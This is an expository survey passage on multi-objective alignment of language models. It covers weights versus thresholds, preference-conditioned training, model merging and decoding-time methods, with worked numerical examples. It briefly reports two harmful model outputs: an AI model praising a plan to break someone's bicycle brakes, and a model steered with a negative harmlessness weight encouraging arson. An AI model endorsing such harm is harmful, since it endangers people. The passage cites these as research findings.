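In one example, a user said they planned to break an annoying acquaintance's bicycle brakes. Three models replied, each trained from the Gemma base model by a different method but with the same weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. The AMoPO model called it a great plan. The weighted-sum model warned of serious trouble but then suggested that the acquaintance might be new to bicycle maintenance. The RACO model told the user not to do it because it was illegal. Chen and colleagues picked this example to show RACO's strengths, but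 it also shows that the same stated weights can produce very different answers under different algorithms.

### Weights on unit-length gradients

Li and colleagues offer P-GAPO, a version of GAPO that takes stated weights λ₁, …, λₘ. It computes a weighted sum of the unit-length gradients, so the scale of each loss doesn't affect the result.

But with two objectives, unit-length gradients can cancel only if their weights are equal. On the segment in the two-loss example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 always leave a net pull of 0.6 towards the best setting for L₁, so training continues to x = 1. The same would happen with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. With equal weights, training stops wherever it first meets the segment. The weights affect the route and speed of training, but the only points on the segment they can specify are its two ends.

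Noise probably makes this problem less severe in language models. If sampling error accounts for most of a gradient's length, that length stays fairly constant, and dividing by it just rescales the objective. The method then behaves much like a weighted sum.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B once for each of four weight vectors, with helpfulness weighted at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better than a weighted sum of rewards at 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum does well at lopsided weights because it can optimize mainly for the main objective without balancing the two.

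### Thresholds

Suppose the developer asks for the lowest possible L₁ with L₂ at or below 1.44. On the segment, L₂ = (1 + x)², so x can be at most 0.2. From any starting point, training should end there, with L₁ = 0.64. If L₂ is multiplied by four, the developer has to raise the limit to 5.76 to keep x at 0.2. Leaving it at 1.44 would move the result to x = −0.4.

The implied weights at x = 0.2 are 0.6 and 0.4, so a developer who had stated those weights would have reached the same point, but setting a threshold doesn't require knowing them in advance. Thresholds can also specify points that no weighted sum reaches. In the earlier example of three tasks that share one direction, requiring a score of at least 0.36 on two tasks selects the balanced direction, though an algorithm that searches by adjusting weights may still fail to find that direction.

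Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early use of thresholds in language models. As Li and colleagues describe it, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the harm score at or below zero. A multiplier on the harm score rises when the score exceeds this limit and falls when the score is below it.

In Li and colleagues' test on PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained this way had an average cost of −1.83, well within the limit, but only 68 per cent of its answers counted as harmless, down from 69 per cent before training. They write the limit as if it applied to every answer, but in this test it held only on average, so very safe answers could offset harmful ones. A developer who publishes a threshold needs to say whether it applies to each answer, to the average, or to the share of answers that fail.

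### MOPO: floors on the chance of being preferred

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, set thresholds on preferences directly. For objective k, let Pₖ be the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to one from a comparison model. Their method, MOPO, chooses one primary objective and solves

maximise P₁ − τ·KL(π, π₀), subject to Pₖ ≥ bₖ for every other objective

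The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from the starting model π₀, and τ sets the penalty for moving. A harmlessness floor of 0.6 means that the judge should prefer the model's answer on that objective at least 60 per cent of the time. A floor is easier to interpret than a weight, and Agnihotri and colleagues ask what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice.

The solution makes an answer a more likely in proportion to

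π₀(a) × exp( (p₁(a) + λ₂p₂(a) + … + λₘpₘ(a)) / τ )

where pₖ(a) is the probability that the judge prefers that particular answer on objective k. This is also the solution for a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the primary objective and λₖ on each of the others. The difference is that the algorithm finds the multipliers λₖ, raising each one while the model is below its floor. Stating a threshold is therefore a way to choose weights by their results.

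A finite dataset can make a model look better than it is, so MOPO compares the floor with a pessimistic estimate of the objective. It gets this estimate by reweighting the data to make the objective look as bad as possible, within a set distance of the starting model.

The practical version loses some of the openness that makes thresholds attractive. Developers rarely know which floors a model can reach, so Agnihotri and colleagues reset each floor during training to a fraction β of the level an earlier version of the model reached. The developer then states how far the level may fall at each reset but does not fix the final level. With β = 0.9, a model that fell to its floor every time would be at 35 per cent of its original level after ten resets.

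Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with several methods on five language models. The table shows average rewards from a three-objective test on Zephyr-7B. Rewards-in-Context and PARM take a user's preferences as input, while MODPO trains on stated weights.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
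| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |

MOPO dominates Rewards-in-Context and MODPO, but neither MOPO nor PARM dominates the other. When helpfulness and harmlessness were the only objectives, MOPO beat PARM on Zephyr, scoring 0.53 and 0.51 against PARM's 0.45 and 0.48. On Mistral-7B, PARM scored 0.48 and 0.47 against MOPO's 0.45 and 0.47, but this gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The abstract's claim that MOPO dominates the baselines is too strong, though MOPO is at least competitive with models that take preferences as input.

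In another test, they set minimum and maximum lengths for Zephyr's answers, and the average length fell within every range they tried. Individual answers could still be too long or too short.

### Choosing between weights and thresholds

A developer can fix the exchange rate between objectives by setting weights, or fix the level of one objective by setting a threshold, but either choice leaves the other quantity open. If the developer in the two-loss example demands that L₂ be at most 0.01, training must go to x = −0.9, where L₁ is 3.61. At that point, each further small reduction in L₂ raises L₁ by 19 times as much. Few developers would knowingly choose weights with that exchange rate, but they could easily set a strict limit without seeing how much it would raise L₁.

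A limit can also be too loose to matter. Requiring L₂ to be at most 5 lets training go to x = 1, as it would without the second objective. Several limits may be impossible to meet together. For example, no setting keeps both L₁ and L₂ at or below 0.25. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, because any list of weights gives training something to minimise.

Thresholds therefore seem better suited to minimum standards, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, provided the developer checks how much meeting them worsens performance on other objectives. Weights make more sense for qualities where any improvement is useful, such as humour and brevity. A developer can combine the two by setting a minimum for harmlessness and weighting everything else.

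### One choice for every user

With either form, a new trade-off requires a new training run. Chen and colleagues needed five runs for each curve and updated all of each model's parameters on eight high-end graphics processors. Like Li and colleagues, they describe the weights as the user's, but training fixes them, so everyone who uses the finished model gets the same weights.

Suppose one user weights L₁ at 0.9 and another weights it at 0.3, so their best settings are x = 0.8 and x = −0.4. If the developer states a weight of 0.8 and trains the model to x = 0.6, the first user's weighted loss is 0.40, close to the minimum of 0.36. The second user's is 1.84, more than double the 0.84 from a model trained for that user. Moving to x = 0.2 would put each user 0.36 above their minimum. This is fairer to the second user but raises the first user's loss by 80 per cent, from 0.40 to 0.72.

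## The view that the trade-off should be an input to the model

A preference-conditioned model could give each of these users their own best setting, which for a weight w on L₁ is x = 2w − 1. At a setting x, a user with that weight has a weighted loss of

(x − (2w − 1))² + 4w(1 − w)

The first term is the extra loss from using a setting meant for another user, and it grows with the square of the distance between the two users' weights. The second is the lowest loss possible for that user. A model trained for equal weights adds only 0.04 to the loss of a user whose weight is 0.6, but 0.64 for a user whose weight is 0.9. If users' weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best fixed setting would give an average loss of 1, compared with 0.67 for a model that adapted to each user.

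### Weights that arrive after training

The argument for conditioning starts from differences between people. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, say that preferences vary widely between users and over time. One person's weights can also change with the task. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, mention people who want empathy in one context and efficiency in another. Neither paper surveys users, so the size of these differences is an assumption.

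*COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, describes a similar problem in Amazon's product search, which has to balance relevance, diversity and business goals. Priorities differ between product categories and kinds of query, and changing the weights for one category or kind of query usually means retraining the ranking model.

Diederik Roijers and colleagues described this situation in multi-objective decision-making in 2013. They distinguished problems where the weights are known before training from problems where they become known only when somebody uses the result. In the first case, the developer needs a single policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each possible action or answer. In the second, the developer needs a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every combination of weights that might come up.

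A developer who states one trade-off assumes that the weights on the objectives are known before training. This is true if the developer is entitled to set the weights, even when users disagree about them, but not if each user may choose, because the developer can't know those choices in advance.

A coverage set can consist of separate models, but three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 would require 66 of them. Conditioning one model on the weights is an idea from reinforcement learning that Lee and colleagues trace back to at least 2011. It isn't the standard choice even in that field, and they cite a recent method that trains a population of policies instead, on the grounds that conditioning scales poorly as the number of objectives grows. Lee and colleagues expect language models to cope better because these models can already follow instructions in a prompt.

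### Three answers and two users

A small case shows how much a shared policy can cost. Suppose somebody asks why the sea has tides, and a model has three possible answers. A long one scores 1 for thoroughness and 0 for brevity, a short one scores 0 and 1, and a middling one scores 0.7 on both. The starting model π₀ gives each answer with probability 1/3. Training maximises the expected weighted score r(a), minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

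V(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π, π₀), with KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Set β = 0.5. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into V(π) leaves

V(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The KL term is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. Its value is β log Z, and the value of any other policy π is lower by exactly β KL(π, π*).

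| Weights on thoroughness and brevity | Long | Short | Middling | Expected scores | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.585 and 0.585 | 0.576 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.534 | 0.108 | 0.358 | 0.785 and 0.358 | 0.664 |

If the second user gets the first user's policy, their weighted score is 0.585 and the penalty is 0.010, so the value falls from about 0.66 to 0.58.

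The developer can reduce this loss by choosing a policy that falls between the two users' preferences. If the users are equally common, the best shared policy is the one for their average weights, 0.7 and 0.3, and each user loses only about 0.02. If one user has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, and each loses 0.088.

With the KL penalty, two preference vectors share a best policy only if switching between them changes every answer's weighted score by the same amount. With two objectives, the gap between the thoroughness and brevity scores must therefore be the same for every answer. Here the gaps are 1, −1 and 0, so every vector has its own best policy.

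The result is weaker without the penalty. Training would then favour the answer with the highest weighted score, which is the middling answer for any weight on thoroughness between 0.3 and 0.7. Everyone in that range could share one policy without losing any weighted score, though a user with a weight of 0.9 would still lose 0.2.

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) makes the general claim, for image and video generators, that a single model can't maximise the weighted reward for an arbitrary preference vector without access to that vector. The example supports this claim, but the preferences don't have to be given as a list of numbers. A user who adds "in one sentence, please" reveals something about their weights, and an ordinary model can respond to that.

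### Where the vector enters the model

Rewards-in-Context puts target scores, rather than preference weights, in the prompt. Reward models first score a collection of existing answers. The developer adds each answer's scores to its prompt and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the answer, so that it learns what an answer with those scores looks like. In later rounds, the model writes new answers and the developer fine-tunes it further on those that score well.

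When someone uses the model, a separate function converts their weights into target scores. This function requires the range of each reward, and it may produce a combination of targets that no answer can reach. He et al. also object that this kind of imitation has no explicit step for improving the policy.

Gupta and colleagues propose MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO), which puts the objective weights in the prompt. At each training step, the developer draws a vector of preference weights, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them before a request. The model generates two answers, and reward models score both on every objective without receiving the weights. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in a DPO update.

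Suppose the two answers are the long and middling ones about tides. The long answer wins 0.9 to 0.7 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but loses 0.5 to 0.7 with equal weights. The same pair therefore gets opposite labels, and the model can fit both only by using the weights in the prompt.

A model can't learn to follow the preference vector from a pair in which one answer is better on both objectives, because the same answer wins under every vector. Lee and colleagues conclude that MO-ODPO needs a starting model whose answers already differ along both objectives. They also note that the loss depends only on which answer has the higher total. If one reward varies far more than the other, it determines most of the labels, so Gupta and colleagues rescale each reward to lie roughly between 0 and 1.

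Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, also puts the weights in the prompt, but it trains with PPO on the weighted reward, so the size of a difference in reward matters as well as its direction. The prompt also includes a description of each objective and an instruction to favour those with higher weights. Without this description, the model covered less of the range of trade-offs near its ends.

Panacea puts the vector in the model's adapter layers. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W of a layer alone and trains a small correction to it. In Panacea, the correction has some components that all preferences share and one component for each objective:

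W + shared components + s(w₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + wₘuₘvₘᵀ)

Training sets the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ and the scale s, while the user's weights w₁, …, wₘ set how strongly each objective's component acts.

Conditional Language Policy keeps a separate copy of some or all parameters for each objective and mixes the copies in the proportions of the preference vector. It samples many vectors during training and optimizes the resulting mixtures, whereas merging finished models leaves the mixtures untrained. Gupta and colleagues object that mixing parameters takes a lot of computation when each query has its own preference weights. They add that combining this approach with preference weights in the prompt can make a model easier to steer.

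Ren and colleagues' method, COS-DPO, conditions the model on the weight vector but needs no reward model. At each training step, it draws weights, gives them to the model as an input, and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses. For language models, it converts the weights into a mask on a trainable prefix, which leaves the model's architecture unchanged.

COS-DPO also allows a second kind of control after training. Let s₀ and s be the scores (for a language model, log-probabilities) that the starting model and the trained model give an answer. The DPO loss depends on them only through β(s − s₀), so a model trained with cβ instead of β would have the scores

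(1 − 1/c)s₀ + (1/c)s

With c = 2, for example, the scores are halfway between the two models' scores. A user could therefore choose how far to depart from the starting model as well as how to weigh the objectives, but would have to run both models.

Golan and colleagues standardise each reward across the images generated for one prompt before applying the vector, so that the reward's scale does not change the effect of the weights. MO-GRPO does much the same for text.

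### MOC: a penalty for straying from the vector

Multi-objective control (MOC), the method of He and colleagues, is motivated by a weakness of weighted sums, which a simple game illustrates. An agent has 200 turns and can spend each one fishing or gathering wood, with a 50 per cent chance of success either way. Wood and fish add up to about 100 however it divides its turns. With a weight of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, the weighted sum is highest when the agent gathers only wood, so a user who wanted a 60–40 split gets no fish.

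In He and colleagues' test, agents trained on weighted sums often ended up with one resource dominating, while a single MOC agent came close to the requested ratios. The numbers in the vector are an exchange rate in a weighted sum, but MOC also uses them as a target for the outcomes.

For language models, MOC repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of requests and give each a preference vector p from a fixed list. With two objectives, the list has eleven vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Write the weights before the request.
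2. Generate an answer to each request and score it with every reward model. Normalise each reward by subtracting its running mean, dividing by twice its running standard deviation and adding 1. Call the results R₁, …, Rₘ.
3. Estimate the advantage Aⱼ for each objective, as in PPO.
4. Compute two training signals. The first, D₁ = Σ pⱼAⱼ, raises the weighted sum of the rewards. The second, D₂ = −Σ (Rⱼ − pⱼ)Aⱼ, moves the rewards towards the vector. Set D₂ to zero if the mean squared difference between the rewards and the vector is no more than 0.1.
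5. Choose c₁ and c₂, neither negative and summing to one, that minimise ‖c₁D₁ + c₂D₂‖². Update the model with the combined signal.

The fifth step solves MGDA's minimum-norm problem, but always with two terms, one for quality and one for adherence to the preference vector, regardless of the number of objectives. Like PAMA, MOC computes the weights from advantages instead of full gradients, so it needs only about as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

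Because c₁ and c₂ sum to one, the combined signal simplifies. While the penalty is active, objective j has an effective weight of

pⱼ − c₂Rⱼ

The penalty thus takes weight away from an objective in proportion to its current reward. Suppose a user requests weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both normalised rewards are at their average of 1, and c₂ is 0.5, as it would be if the two advantages were equal in size and uncorrelated. The effective weights are then 0.4 and −0.4. This spreads out the outcomes for different vectors, but it also trains the model against the second objective, to which the user gave a small positive weight.

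The normalisation adds to the problem. Each normalised reward averages 1, but the two weights sum to 1 and so average 0.5. With equal weights and average rewards, the penalty therefore pushes both rewards down towards one standard deviation below their mean.

He and colleagues report better experimental results than the formulas would suggest. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with the penalty alone gave a hypervolume of 1.9, and training on the weighted sum alone gave 6.3. The full method reached 10.9, and its outcomes followed the order of the requested weights more closely.

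### Which vectors to train on

Most conditioned models are trained to do well on average over preference vectors sampled from some distribution. With unlimited capacity and training time, the distribution would hardly matter as long as it covered every region, because the model could learn the best behaviour for each vector separately. In practice, all the vectors share parameters and a limited number of updates, so those sampled more often have more influence on what the model learns.

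The weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces vectors of non-negative numbers that sum to one. In its symmetric form, a single parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread across objectives. With α = 1, every vector is equally likely. Smaller values favour vectors that put nearly all the weight on one objective, and larger values favour nearly equal weights.

The two-loss example shows the effect if the model has very limited capacity. Suppose it can store only two values of x and uses whichever is closer to the user's best setting. Minimising the average loss gives these results:

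| α | Stored values of x | Extra loss at equal weights | Extra loss with all weight on one objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.64 and 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Sampling preference vectors near the ends of the range during training produces a model with two distinct behaviours and no good compromise, while sampling near the centre produces one whose behaviour barely changes with the vector.

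Gupta and colleagues saw both failures in language models. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a model with a low α could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, where the objectives were quality and factual consistency, a high α made the model's outcomes cluster around one point. The best α values they found were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

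Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal. Of the three values of α they tried, 5 was the best for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair and the worst for the humour and helpfulness pair. A developer can search for a good α, but each candidate requires a training run, and the vectors that need more training may change as the model improves.

Averaging can also hide poor results on a minority of the vectors. Suppose that a tenth of the vectors are hard to serve. One model has a return of 1.5 on the easy vectors and 0.5 on the hard ones, while another has a return of 1 on all of them. Training on the average favours the first model, which averages 1.4, even though its worst return is half the second's.

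### MAESTRO: an adversary that chooses the vectors

MAESTRO changes the distribution during training. One part of the algorithm, the adversary, shifts it towards vectors with low returns, and the model then trains on vectors from the new distribution. The formal objective is

max over θ of ( min over α of E[ w·r ] )

where θ stands for the model's parameters, r is the list of rewards and the expectation includes vectors w drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution now has a separate parameter αᵢ for each objective, so it can lean towards one of them. All the parameters start at 1. Each round has five steps:

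1. Draw eight requests, give each a vector from the current distribution, and generate and score the answers.
2. Replace each reward by a relative score between 0 and 1. For answer j, this is the average of the sigmoid σ(rⱼ − rₖ) over the other answers k in the batch. The feedback Fⱼ for a vector is the weighted sum of its answer's relative scores.
3. For each objective i, average (Fⱼ − b)(log wⱼᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(S)) over the batch to get gᵢ. Here b is the mean feedback, S is the sum of the α values and ψ is the digamma function. The second bracket measures how raising αᵢ would change the log-probability of drawing that vector.
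4. Multiply each αᵢ by exp(−0.1gᵢ) and keep it between 0.001 and 100. The factor 0.1 becomes 0.3 with three objectives.
5. Draw 64 requests with vectors from the new distribution, and train the model on them with PPO, using the original rewards and the weights in each vector.

A small example shows the direction of the update. The batch has three vectors, (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with feedback of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. When both α values are 1, the second bracket in step 3 simplifies to log w + 1. Both gᵢ are then −0.023, so both α values rise by about 0.2 per cent. This shifts the distribution very slightly towards equal weights, where the feedback was lowest.

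The relative scores stop a reward with a large range from controlling the adversary. They don't affect the rewards in step 5, so the scale of each objective still influences the trade-off the model learns for a given weight.

Lee and colleagues let the adversary choose a distribution over vectors instead of a single worst vector. Choosing a single vector would concentrate all the training on it, and the choice could jump when another vector became worse. The upper limit on α keeps the distribution somewhat spread out, and the lower limit keeps the estimates in step 3 from becoming too noisy.

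The KL penalty also needs care. If part of the model has not yet learned to use the vector, each reward affects that part in proportion to its average weight, which is one half when two objectives have equal weight on average. The penalty on that part is then twice as strong relative to each reward as it would be in a model trained for one objective. Lee and colleagues got better results after lowering the penalty coefficient to compensate, but those runs also had a looser limit on the total change, which may explain part of the gain.

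MAESTRO matched or beat the best of the three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. The gain was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and much larger for humour and helpfulness.

The minimax objective explains this success less well than it seems to. A low return doesn't necessarily mean that the model serves a vector badly, because the best possible return is lower for some vectors than for others. In the tides example, a perfectly conditioned model earns 0.576 at equal weights and 0.664 at 0.9 and 0.1. An adversary would shift towards equal weights even though the model couldn't improve there. A model that ignored the vector and always used the balanced policy would earn 0.576 from every user, so its worst return would equal the conditioned model's.

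Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a solution to the minimax problem need not be Pareto optimal at every vector. Keeping the distribution spread out helps, because a well-conditioned model beats a fixed policy on average over any range of vectors whose best policies differ. Much of the benefit probably also comes from step 5, where the model practises on many vectors and is rewarded according to each one. An adversary could instead pick the vector where the model's return falls furthest below the best possible return. But the developer would first have to find the best return for each vector, and the direct way to do that is to train a separate model for each one.

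## Ways to offer users a choice without a conditioned model

Developers can let users set the trade-off without training a conditioned model. A slider between helpfulness and harmlessness could control a conditioned model, but it could also blend two ordinary models, add a sentence to the prompt or switch between finished models.

### Averaging the parameters of specialised models

In the two-loss example, training on L₁ alone ends at x = 1 and training on L₂ alone ends at x = −1. Averaging these two settings with a user's weights, w and 1 − w, gives x = 2w − 1, which is that user's best setting. Two training runs are therefore enough to reach the whole Pareto set.

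*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to neural networks. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same starting model on each of m rewards, producing experts with parameters θ₁, …, θₘ. To serve a preference, the developer computes λ₁θ₁ + … + λₘθₘ and runs the result as a single model. The coefficients λ₁, …, λₘ can be the user's weights on the rewards, or the developer can try several mixtures on sample requests and keep the one that ranks highest by the user's criterion. Both methods came close to the best mixture in an image-captioning test.

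It isn't obvious why averaging should work in a network with billions of parameters. Rame and colleagues assume that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. Their experiments support this, and they think it holds because the experts start from the same model and so stay close together. The assumption fails for networks trained from scratch.

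Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, show that merging two experts that behave identically can produce a broken model. An attention layer compares words using the product of two matrices, so reversing the signs of both matrices changes nothing. But an equal average of the original and reversed matrices is zero, which leaves the layer unable to tell words apart. Fine-tuning from a shared start makes this extreme case unlikely, but Shi and colleagues also prove that in some cases no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy.

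Even without such failures, the merged model may be off the Pareto front. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts end at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so averaging them equally gives a merged model at (2, 0), where the rewards are −2 and −5. Training directly on weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives about −1.96 and −4.13, which are both higher. The merged model is not on the Pareto front because r₂ falls off faster in y than in x, which makes the Pareto set a curve rather than the straight line between the experts.

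Xie and colleagues' remedy is to train each expert on a mixture of rewards, with weight β on its main objective and the rest shared equally among the others. The experts then start closer together on the curve. With two objectives, the coefficient on the first expert becomes

λ₁ = (w − (1 − β)) / (2β − 1)

and the second expert gets 1 − λ₁. If β = 0.6 and a user's weight on the first objective is 0.9, the coefficients are 2.5 and −1.5, so the merged model lies well beyond both experts. The table shows how far each merged model falls short of the best weighted reward in the example.

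| Method | Shortfall at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Shortfall at weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Bone Soups, β = 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Bone Soups, β = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Experts trained on nearly equal weights are excellent for users near the middle of the preference range but slightly worse than ordinary experts for users near the end, so the developer has to choose β to suit the likely users. Xie and colleagues tried β values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the training steps and kept the one that gave the largest hypervolume.

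### Mixing next-token distributions

Merging predictions avoids the problems of merging parameters. In Rame and colleagues' captioning test, averaging the experts' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters but doubled the compute needed to run the model.

Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), derives the mixture from the KL-regularised optimum. If expert i is the best policy for reward rᵢ, its probability for an answer a is proportional to π₀(a) exp(rᵢ(a)/β), where β is now the KL penalty. Raising each expert's probability to the power of the user's weight and multiplying the results gives

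π₁(a)^w₁ × … × πₘ(a)^wₘ ∝ π₀(a) exp( (w₁r₁(a) + … + wₘrₘ(a)) / β )

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward. In the tides example, the thoroughness expert gives the long, short and middling answers with probabilities 0.594, 0.080 and 0.326, and the brevity expert swaps the first two probabilities. Multiplying the square roots of the two experts' probabilities for each answer and rescaling gives 0.286, 0.286 and 0.427, the same as training on equal weights.

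But this result applies to whole answers, and a language model generates one token at a time, so MOD applies the formula to each token and picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose the long and short answers both begin with "Because" and the middling one begins with "Tides". Both experts give "Because" a probability of 0.674, so MOD chooses it and can no longer produce the middling answer, although that is the most likely answer under the correct mixture. The experts' probabilities for the first word don't show that they disagree about what should follow. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

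The derivation also assumes that the experts share a starting model and penalty. In practice, MOD only requires them to share a token vocabulary, and Shi and colleagues used it to combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45 on coding, compared with 42 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22, lower than any of the three models alone.

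MOD accepts negative weights. When Shi and colleagues set the weights to 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave encouraging advice about arson. A developer who lets users set these weights has to restrict the values they can enter.

### Choosing among candidate continuations

Controlled decoding uses one ordinary model and a separate value function for each objective. Each value function predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The model writes several candidates for the next stretch of text, the value functions score them, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score, using weights that a user could set.

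Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, remove that choice. Their method, RMOD, computes the weights itself for each block of text by minimising

log Σ π₀(z) exp( κ(w₁V₁(z) + … + wₘVₘ(z)) )

over all weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The sum runs over the candidate blocks z, Vᵢ(z) is the predicted reward for objective i, and κ sets how strongly the rewards count against staying close to the original model. These are the worst-case weights. A large κ puts most of the weight on the objective that is doing worst, and a small one keeps the weights more even. For the three answers about tides, the weights are equal by symmetry, so RMOD picks the middling answer even for a user who wants a short one.

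RMOD therefore has the algorithm choose the trade-off, using a robust rule while the model writes. Like Fast RL, it is sensitive to the scale and zero point of each reward. With GPT-4o as judge, RMOD beat the original model on the worse-served objective 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for controlled decoding with equal weights. On 1,024 prompts, the size of the main test, a gap that small could be due to chance.

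RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens when generating and scoring 16 candidates per block, about ten times as long as the plain model. Computing the weights added little, since ordinary controlled decoding took 3.14 seconds. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on RMOD's answers, which restored the original speed, but the resulting model had only one fixed behaviour.

### Asking in plain language

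Users can give the model an instruction such as "be brief, but don't leave out the safety warnings". This needs no extra training or storage, and users can name an objective that the developer never thought of.

In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested adding preferences to the prompt on 945 requests, each with four preferences drawn from a list of 107. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. With the preferences in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 3.66 to 4.19, and the share of its answers scoring at least 3 on all four preferences rose from 43 to 70 per cent. Qwen3-0.6B's average rose only from 2.58 to 2.78. These are small models, and stronger ones probably follow such instructions better.

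Saying how much each preference should count is harder. When Luo and colleagues wrote different weights for helpfulness and humour into the prompt, the answers scored well but their trade-offs were unevenly spread. An ordinary model has learned what "funny" means but has not been trained to distinguish 40 per cent funny from 60 per cent.

Their method, MATO, turns the instructions into numerical controls without any training. For each token, it does the following:

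1. Run the model without preferences, once with each preference alone, and once with all the preferences and the user's weights in a single instruction.
2. For each preference, compare the probability of the text so far with and without that preference in the prompt. The logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by a constant, is a substitute reward R̂ᵢ.
3. Multiply each of the user's weights by exp(−R̂ᵢ/τ) and rescale the results to sum to one, so that preferences that have fallen behind gain weight.
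4. Raise the single-preference distributions to the powers of these new weights, and multiply them together and by the distribution from the combined instruction.
5. Adjust the result in 80 small steps that move it further from the model's behaviour without preferences, with penalties for moving too far, and draw the next token from it.

The third step changes what the user's weights mean. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the substitute rewards so far are 3 and 1, and τ = 1, as in the experiments. The new weights are 0.35 and 0.65, so the second preference now counts for more. The weights become equal when the first preference's substitute reward is log 4 (about 1.39) higher than the second's, regardless of the answer's length. The user's weights therefore act partly as an initial advantage rather than a fixed trade-off, although the combined instruction repeats them at every token.

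MATO raised the average score to 4.30 on Qwen3-8B and 2.99 on Qwen3-0.6B. The plain instruction alone produced about four fifths of that gain on the larger model and half on the smaller one. MATO also depends on the model's ability to interpret each preference on its own, because it derives the substitute rewards from the model's response to the instruction.

### Storage and running costs

For m objectives, the methods compare as follows.

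| Method | What the developer stores | Work per token | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | m experts | One run of a merged model | Same architecture and starting model |
| MOD | m experts | m runs | Same token vocabulary |
| Controlled decoding, RMOD | One model, m value functions | Several candidates to write and score | Accurate predictions from partial answers |
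| Plain instruction | One model | One run, with a longer prompt | Good instruction following |
| MATO | One model | m + 2 runs and 80 adjustments | A usable response to each preference alone |

Experts can share most of their parameters if the developer trains them as adapters, but merging them requires a new set of parameters whenever the preference vector changes. Luo and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per token for a model with fixed weights, 0.12 for MOD and 0.16 for MATO.

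Avoiding a conditioned model doesn't necessarily reduce training time either. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to train, less than half as many as any method they compared it with. They also object that soups and MOD assemble the intermediate trade-offs by a rule rather than optimising them in training.

### A menu of finished models

The simplest option is to keep several finished models, discard those that another dominates, and let users choose among the rest by label. Each model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, and the developer can test them all before release. Labels should describe measured behaviour, such as "shorter answers, fewer explanations", because the same objective weights can produce different behaviour under different training algorithms.

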